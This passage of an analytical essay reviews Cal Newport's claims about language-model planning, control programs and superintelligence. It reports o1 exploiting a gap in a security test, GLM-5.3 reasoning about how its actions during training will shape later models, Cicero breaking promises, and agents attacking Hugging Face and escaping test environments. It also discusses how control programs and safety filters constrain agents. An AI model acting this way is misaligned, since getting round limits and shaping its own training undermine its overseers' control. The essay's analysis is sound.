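Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, point out that this evidence consisted of a few examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't check. They ran a simpler test on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal numbers over lines that ended in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and took the difference. Then they added this difference to the model's numbers at one position at or near the end of a poem's first line. The end of the second line, many tokens later, tended to switch to the new rhyme. One model's line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

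They also checked whether the words between the first line and the final word lead up to the rhyme. They removed that line and that word, then had each model complete what was left. Every model they tested chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict.

So a language model, which Newport compared to a near-sighted frog hopping between lily pads, can aim for a particular word several words ahead. The effect appears in models with 1 billion parameters, so GPT-4 probably had it too. But Newport meant more by planning than aiming for a rhyme. Haiku had two candidate words available, and the experiment doesn't show that it worked out what would follow from each before choosing.

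Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used a task that requires real look-ahead. The prompt lists connections that form several paths of equal length from one starting point. It also gives the last stop on one path, and the model must immediately name the first stop on that path. If the paths from S are A–D–G and B–E–H, and the given last stop is H, the model has to trace back from H to E to B, because nothing about A or B alone shows which one leads to H.

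A tiny transformer trained from scratch learned to do this for paths of up to three steps. GPT-4o managed five steps after extra training on the task, and GPT-5.4 managed seven with its written reasoning turned off. To pass, a model only had to do detectably better than guessing.

These numbers support Newport's claim about model size, since the enormous increase from 1.6 million parameters to GPT-4o added only two steps. His claim that more intense training can't help either is harder to defend. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers, trained on a mixture of short and long paths, handled at least 15 steps in a single pass. The low limit therefore seems to come from what models learn without easier examples to build on, rather than from the design of the transformer.

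When the team taught models to write out the path as they traced it, the models solved 20-step problems, the longest the team tried. The training took only 20 updates.

### Blocks, before and after o1

On 12 September 2024, six months after the column, OpenAI released o1, a product built around the loop. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes o1 as a large language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts that earn a reward more likely. According to OpenAI, this training taught o1 to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when one wasn't working. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1 solved an average of 74 percent of the problems, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o.

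Block stacking, one of the tasks Newport had listed among GPT-4's failures, is a more direct test of planning. Each problem gives a starting arrangement of blocks and a goal, and the model must list the moves that lead from one to the other. A research group at Arizona State University had been using the test since 2022 to find out whether language models, which it called "n-gram models on steroids" in Communications of the ACM, could plan. (An n-gram model counts short runs of words, much like Newport's voting scheme.)

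A week after o1's release, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported results on 600 problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved about 35 percent, the best model without o1's kind of training solved 63 percent, and o1-preview solved 97.8 percent. The group also disguised the problems by replacing the familiar words with unrelated ones, which changes nothing for anyone who reasons from the rules. No earlier model reached 5 percent on the disguised problems, while o1-preview solved 52.8 percent.

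On bigger problems, o1-preview did much worse. It solved only 23.6 percent of 110 problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and required at least 20 moves. When the group gave it impossible goals, it correctly labelled 27 percent as impossible and wrote a complete but useless plan for 54 percent.

Later models did much better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks. They gave the models no tools and checked every plan with a separate program. For comparison, they ran classical planners, which are programs built to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They later updated the paper to include 2026 models.

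| System | Solved out of 360 | Solved with all names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 found one valid plan 1,729 steps long. Memory of similar puzzles doesn't explain Gemini's score on the disguised problems. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem despite the disguise. But on the four kinds it never recognised, it solved 134 disguised problems, compared with 141 undisguised ones.

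Some planning problems can be solved with little foresight. In block stacking, Gemini often unstacked everything onto the table and built the goal from scratch, which works without comparing possible futures. Corrêa and colleagues found that the models did best on problems where the same pattern of actions repeats. Sokoban takes more foresight because the player can push boxes but never pull them, so a careless push can ruin the game many moves later. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, and the best classical planner solved 22.

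Fifteen is still well above zero, and it is hard to see how a model could solve Sokoban puzzles of this kind without working out where its moves lead. So a language model that writes out its steps can plan in Newport's sense, though not reliably. In late 2025, more than a year after o1, Newport still wrote that a deployed language model "doesn't plot or plan or learn". That is close to the truth for a single pass, but wrong about what happens when the model writes a thousand tokens of trial and error before it answers.

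Written reasoning helps with some parts of planning more than others. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 1,040 questions to open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Written reasoning made the models better at judging whether an action was allowed and what it would change, but hardly helped them judge whether a goal could be reached. Giving them files to list the positions they had visited and the dead ends they had found didn't help much with that either. This fits o1-preview's trouble with impossible goals. To show that a goal is impossible, a model has to rule out every plan, whereas one working plan is enough to show that it is possible. The models in this study were small, so the best current ones may do better.

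Performance also varies widely between models when a plan involves many outside tools. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tests whether a model can find the right tools in a very large collection and use them in sequence. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 77 percent of the time, and most other models succeeded less than 60 percent of the time.

### What became of Q\*

The reply under Newport's post had cited Q\* as a sign that OpenAI was building separate models to work alongside language models. OpenAI later renamed the project Strawberry, according to The Star's *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024). Metz (2024) reported in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* that Strawberry was the internal name for o1. So the project that was supposed to supply the planning engine produced a language model that writes notes to itself. Noam Brown, one of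 the o1 researchers, discussed the model in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

OpenAI didn't publish o1's design, and outsiders at first suspected that a hidden search program was choosing among its chains of thought. Valmeekam and colleagues thought something like that was possible. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* argues that all the "search" took place during training, and *o1 a technical primer* also concludes that o1 runs no explicit search algorithm, but both are inferences from outside the company. DeepSeek-R1 is better evidence because its developer published the parameters, so anyone can run the model without a planner. It solved 157 of Corrêa's 360 problems.

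Planning therefore doesn't need a separate engine. The reply was partly right about where the methods would come from, since reinforcement learning had earlier produced AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. But OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model itself, rather than to build a separate engine to work with it.

The reply was also right about efficiency. On the small block problems, o1-preview took 40 seconds on average and cost about $42 per hundred problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. It also guarantees that its plans are correct, which no language model does. In Corrêa's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for 115 problems, and a user without the checking program would have had trouble telling which ones.

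For this reason, the Arizona State group prefers to pair a language model with an outside checker, which rejects bad plans until the model produces a good one. This is close to the combination Newport had in mind. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) argues that such a system can sometimes match o1 for much less money, and that o1 can replace the language model in it.

Checkers and classical planners need someone to first write down, in a formal language, every possible action and what it changes, which limits their use for Newport's own examples. That is practical for blocks and delivery trucks, but nobody has such a description of a serious conversation, so a planner can't search for the reply that would best improve the mood. A language model can at least try, but none of these benchmarks measures how well it does.

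## Summer 2024 to 2026: his case against fear of AI and the replies

After the 2023 column, people told Newport that programmers were already combining language models with other software that kept track of things for them. He answered in the summer of 2024 in *Debunking The AI Reset*, a podcast episode whose main segment he called "Defusing AI Panic". He agreed that the combined system is the one that matters, but he thought there was little to fear from it because people write the added software. Two years later he asked Congress to investigate the companies that build such systems.

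### The control program

Newport wanted to calm what he called the "alien mind fear", the worry that a company will train a bigger model and find that it has made something dangerously clever. He said that a language model on its own, however big, only takes in text and produces a token. Separate software controls what text the model gets and what happens to its output. He called this software control logic, and later a control program, and sorted it into four layers.

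| Layer | What the control program does | Newport's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adds each token to the text and calls the model again; pastes in the earlier conversation | ChatGPT |
| 1 | Rewrites the user's request and acts on the model's reply | Gemini searching the web; plug-ins that book flights |
| 2 | Keeps track of a plan and calls the model many times | Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy; Devin, which writes software |
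| 3 | Would keep track of intentions and a picture of the world, and direct several models | None so far; perhaps a general intelligence |

In the flight example, the control program has the model turn a chatty request into a fixed format, such as a date and a destination. The program sends these details to the booking service, then has the model describe the results in polite English. The model has no direct access to the airline's computers, so if the program is written to block any payment over $500, nothing the model writes can change that.

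Meta's Cicero plays Diplomacy, a game in which players negotiate in private and often betray each other. Its language model puts the players' messages into a form that a planning program can use, and the planner simulates what would happen if a given player were lying. Newport said the developers didn't want Cicero to lie to people, so they had the planner leave out moves that involved lies.

People write the control programs in layers 0 to 2 by hand, so Newport concluded, "We know exactly what they do." He argued that builders should therefore put their intentions into these programs, as spending limits and forbidden actions, however mysterious the model is. He called this intentional artificial intelligence, shortened to iAI in his show notes. He also wanted the law to hold builders liable for whatever their systems do, even if they argue that AI is unpredictable.

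### What a builder can predict

The flight program gets a few facts from the model and chooses the action itself. A different control program could describe the situation to the model, ask what to do next, run whatever command comes back, add the result to the description and repeat. That program is easy to understand, but nobody can tell from reading it which commands will run, because they come from the model, which Newport agrees people can't interpret.

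Newport's layers sort systems by how much the control program does. For safety, what picks the action and which actions are available matter more. If the program allows only ten actions, its builder can check the worst result of each without knowing which one the model will pick. The builder has no such list to check when the model can write any command.

Long tasks make this worse. Suppose one command in a thousand is harmful and each command is independent of the rest (both are simplifications). The chance of at least one harmful command is about 1 percent in a task of 10 steps and 63 percent in a task of 1,000. A filter that catches nine out of ten harmful commands would cut the 63 percent to about 10 percent.

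Newport did discuss a mild version of the problem. A builder might forget the price check and end up with a $20,000 first-class ticket, or let the model's code run up $100,000 in cloud-computing charges. He considered such mistakes very different from a system turning out smarter than anyone expected. But a builder has to think of each check in advance, and a more capable model will come up with more actions the builder didn't anticipate.

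Cicero is also a poor example of a hand-written planner. Meta trained the networks that evaluate its moves partly by having the program play against itself. The honesty rule applied to the moves Cicero was planning when it sent a message, but the planner could change those moves afterwards. Some of its published games include broken promises.

The liability proposal doesn't depend on the claim about prediction. The common law holds the keeper of a tiger liable for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was, because tigers are dangerous and nobody can fully tame them. But liability does little about harm too large for any company to pay for.

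Newport also conceded that, in theory, someone could write a control program that uses a language model to write a better control program, and so on up to a runaway superintelligence. He said that nobody knew how to do this, that "no one's really working on" it and that it wouldn't happen by accident.

### August 2025: a forecast of slower progress

In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a lukewarm reception, Newport published a New Yorker column called "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" In a post of the same title about the column, he asked whether current AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while".

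He explained that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had been big leaps because OpenAI kept enlarging the model and extending its pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. After GPT-4, the same approach brought smaller gains, and the companies turned to post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task. He compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. In an NPR interview carried by WUSF (2025), he said that making models bigger and training them longer "has stopped working across the board", and that progress had become much slower.

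Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* grouped the column with similar headlines in New Scientist and the Financial Times as "obituaries for AI progress". The forecast can now be checked against fourteen months of results. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored his own predictions and other people's. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted in the month of Newport's column that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

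Todd writes that AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem that September, though formal validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem was around 2054. Gary Marcus, a critic Newport quoted in support of his case, had called one early prediction of such results "pure fantasy".

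Newport could answer that mathematics is the sort of narrow task he had in mind. A computer can check the answers to FrontierMath problems automatically, which makes it easy to reward correct attempts in training. But programming improved quickly too. Todd had predicted that AI would score 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, and it reached 53 percent a year before that. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a person three hours, and it reached that level in April.

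Post-training could itself be scaled up. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese company Z.ai improved its GLM model by applying the previous version's fine-tuning recipe to a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. The new model was good enough at hacking that Z.ai delayed publishing its parameters. Newport was right that the industry had shifted to post-training, but he badly underestimated how much it would improve models.

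Todd's "almost everyone" is a little too broad. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The big surprise in mathematics came in 2026.

On the economy, Newport's skepticism looks better. He was answering company leaders such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had said that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on employment or GDP so far. Newport had also quoted Marcus, who said he heard few companies say that 2025's models were much more useful to them than 2024's. That is harder to reconcile with the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had reached a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding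 record of prediction, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

Several readers objected to the title rather than the evidence. Interactivist's *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This? (Rolls Eyes)* (2025) complained that Newport used "A.I." and "language model" interchangeably, so that a limit on one looked like a limit on the other. A commenter under Newport's post wrote that human brains do things no AI can yet do, and run on "algorithms and science, not magic". If so, better AI must be possible, whatever happens to language models. But this doesn't show when it will arrive, and Newport asked only about "a while".

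### Unpredictable or uncontrollable

In November 2025 Newport replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein that companies can't fully control the AI they have now, and that a much more powerful AI would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own aims. He mentioned a security test in which OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into a server and read a secret file. The server wasn't running because the testers had made a mistake, but the model found another opening in the test system, started the server and got the file from it.

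In *The Case Against Superintelligence*, Newport said that such agents are unpredictable rather than hard to control. A control program had prompted the model for the next step and then carried it out. The model had probably been trained on articles about what to do when a server is down, and it produced similar text. He compared the arrangement to strapping a weedwhacker to a golden retriever, which may wreck the television without planning to.

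A system can indeed be unpredictable without being uncontrollable. Nobody can predict the roll of a die, but it will always land between one and six. An unpredictable system is under control as long as something keeps its results within acceptable limits, but the limits on o1 had a gap.

Dotterrer, a regular listener who agrees with Newport on many other subjects, thinks the o1 example "defeats his point". Dotterrer's essay on the episode, *In Defense of Superintelligence*, takes up Yudkowsky's idea of steering. A chess engine steers the board towards positions in which it wins, and its opponent loses whether or not the engine wants anything. An agent can likewise push events somewhere its makers don't want, even if it has no inner life. Yudkowsky had told Klein that he preferred to talk about steering rather than what an AI wants. But Newport described him as saying that o1 was unhappy and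 trying to free itself, which he doesn't say in the clips Newport played.

The test is a mild case, though, because the model got the file it had been told to get. Dotterrer assumes that OpenAI had worked hard to prevent this kind of shortcut, but the testers forgot to start the server, so they may not have been that careful.

Newport's explanation also relies on an outdated account of training. He said that the model's only goal is to guess how a real text continues. This fairly describes GPT-3 before OpenAI tuned it, but OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which favours steps that work even if no document contains them. Newport knew about this kind of training, since his August column was largely about it.

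"There are no intentions. There are no plans," Newport said of AI agents, much as he had said in 2023 that ChatGPT has no incentives. In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research published evidence on this in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. The lab found that Z.ai's model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape later models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

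This is evidence that a model can treat its own training as something to influence, which is a kind of planning unless planning requires a mind. It isn't evidence that GLM-5.3 is conscious or has one lasting goal of its own. The behaviour was occasional, and the goals seemed to be ones the model attributed to other people. Such reasoning is also hard to interpret. OpenAI found that some of its models wrote such elaborate reasoning about being tested or trained that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training.

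### Tyrannosaurus fences

Newport's larger complaint was that Yudkowsky never explained how anyone would build a superintelligence. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport imagined a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would want to know why the speaker expected anyone to clone one. Newport thinks that people who worry about AI spent years asking what would happen if superintelligence existed, and after ChatGPT came out they forgot that the question was hypothetical. On the podcast he called this the "philosopher's fallacy".

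A commenter who described himself as a safety researcher skeptical of language models agreed that they won't lead to superintelligence and that it won't arrive within five years. But he changed the analogy, saying that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and the skeptics among them expected it to take 15 years instead of five, people should certainly be giving talks about fences. He thought superintelligence within 20 years was about as likely as not, and pointed out that people plan 20 years ahead for retirement and roads. Another reader replied that such forecasts have a poor record, giving the example of fusion power, which is always said to be 15 years away.

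The analogy depends on how close superintelligence is, and Newport did make a technical argument about that. Most accounts of superintelligence rely on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a slightly better AI, which builds a better one still. Newport said that a language model could write code for an AI smarter than any people can build only if its training data contained such code. He argued that the process can't start because no such code exists.

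Dotterrer answered that models learn patterns and can combine them into something new. AI's solutions to unsolved mathematics problems in 2026 support Dotterrer, because the training data could not have contained them. They remove Newport's reason for calling self-improvement exceedingly unlikely. They don't show that AI can improve itself without limit, since designing a better AI also takes experiments, computing power and time. Dotterrer thinks a slower form of self-improvement is already under way, with researchers using AI to speed up AI research.

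Newport's other evidence was a chart showing falling traffic to "vibe coding" tools, which write whole programs from a user's description. Dotterrer noted that the chart left out popular coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code. Dotterrer also called it a non sequitur to conclude from slower progress that superintelligence isn't feasible, because a slowdown affects only when it would arrive.

### September 2026: asking for intervention

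In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Newport responded the next day with *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

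He described an agent in much the same terms as before, as an ordinary program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do. But the program that was supposed to keep the model in check in 2024 now "blindly executes" whatever the model suggests. He thought the danger came from agents with four further properties:

- They have hacking tools.
- Their models have had the guardrails removed.
- Their control programs make few or no safety checks.
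- They run for very long periods, sometimes days, with nobody watching.

Ordinary coding agents didn't worry him, because their builders give them long lists of forbidden commands. He cited an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of coding-agent records that found no high-severity incidents.

During a hacking test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newport called the experiment negligent. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he predicted more "cyber mayhem" of this kind rather than a catastrophe.

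Newport's theory of agents had changed less than his opinion of the people who build them. He still thought they could put their intentions into the control program, but he no longer trusted them to do it. In 2024 he had told builders not to let a control program install an improved version of itself, and he thought nobody was trying to. He had visited OpenAI and described a company busy with practical matters such as copyright and models that fit on a phone. Now he wrote that the companies were reportedly letting agents update parts of their own code, and that a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence was driving the companies to take risks.

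He still denied that the companies could build a superintelligence. His title calls it a fairy tale, but in the post he claims only that such machines are many key innovations away and that "we don't even know if they're possible." One reader couldn't follow this, given the pace of progress. The reader wrote that the best models scored no more than 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a hard reasoning test without language, early that year and had solved it by September. Another reader replied that benchmarks test knowledge rather than raw intelligence. Newport had meanwhile adopted his critics' distinction between AI and language models, and now used it to argue that slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't slow down AI in general.

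In a *New York Times* op-ed on 24 September, he called on Congress to investigate the two companies. According to his summary in *It's Time to Investigate the AI Labs* (2026), he wanted to know which experiments were causing the trouble, what safety procedures were in place for them and how far apocalyptic beliefs influenced the companies' decisions. He also asked why prosecutors shouldn't pursue companies that run systems they know are likely to commit crimes. This extends his 2024 idea about liability considerably.

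None of this requires superintelligence, so people who disagree with Newport about that can still support an investigation. His claim that the companies could give up these agents with "essentially zero impact" on projected revenue is more doubtful. He gave no figures, and customers may well want agents that can work for days without supervision, even if they have no use for the hacking tools.

A reader also disputed his explanation of the companies' motives. The reader wrote that Kimi K3 and models from Meta had escaped their test environments too, so the problem wasn't just two strange companies. The reader argued that developers have to test dangerous agents because competitors, criminals and governments will use them anyway. That is a reason to run the tests in more secure environments, which is what Newport was asking for. But Congress can't easily call Moonshot, the Chinese company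 behind Kimi K3, to a hearing.
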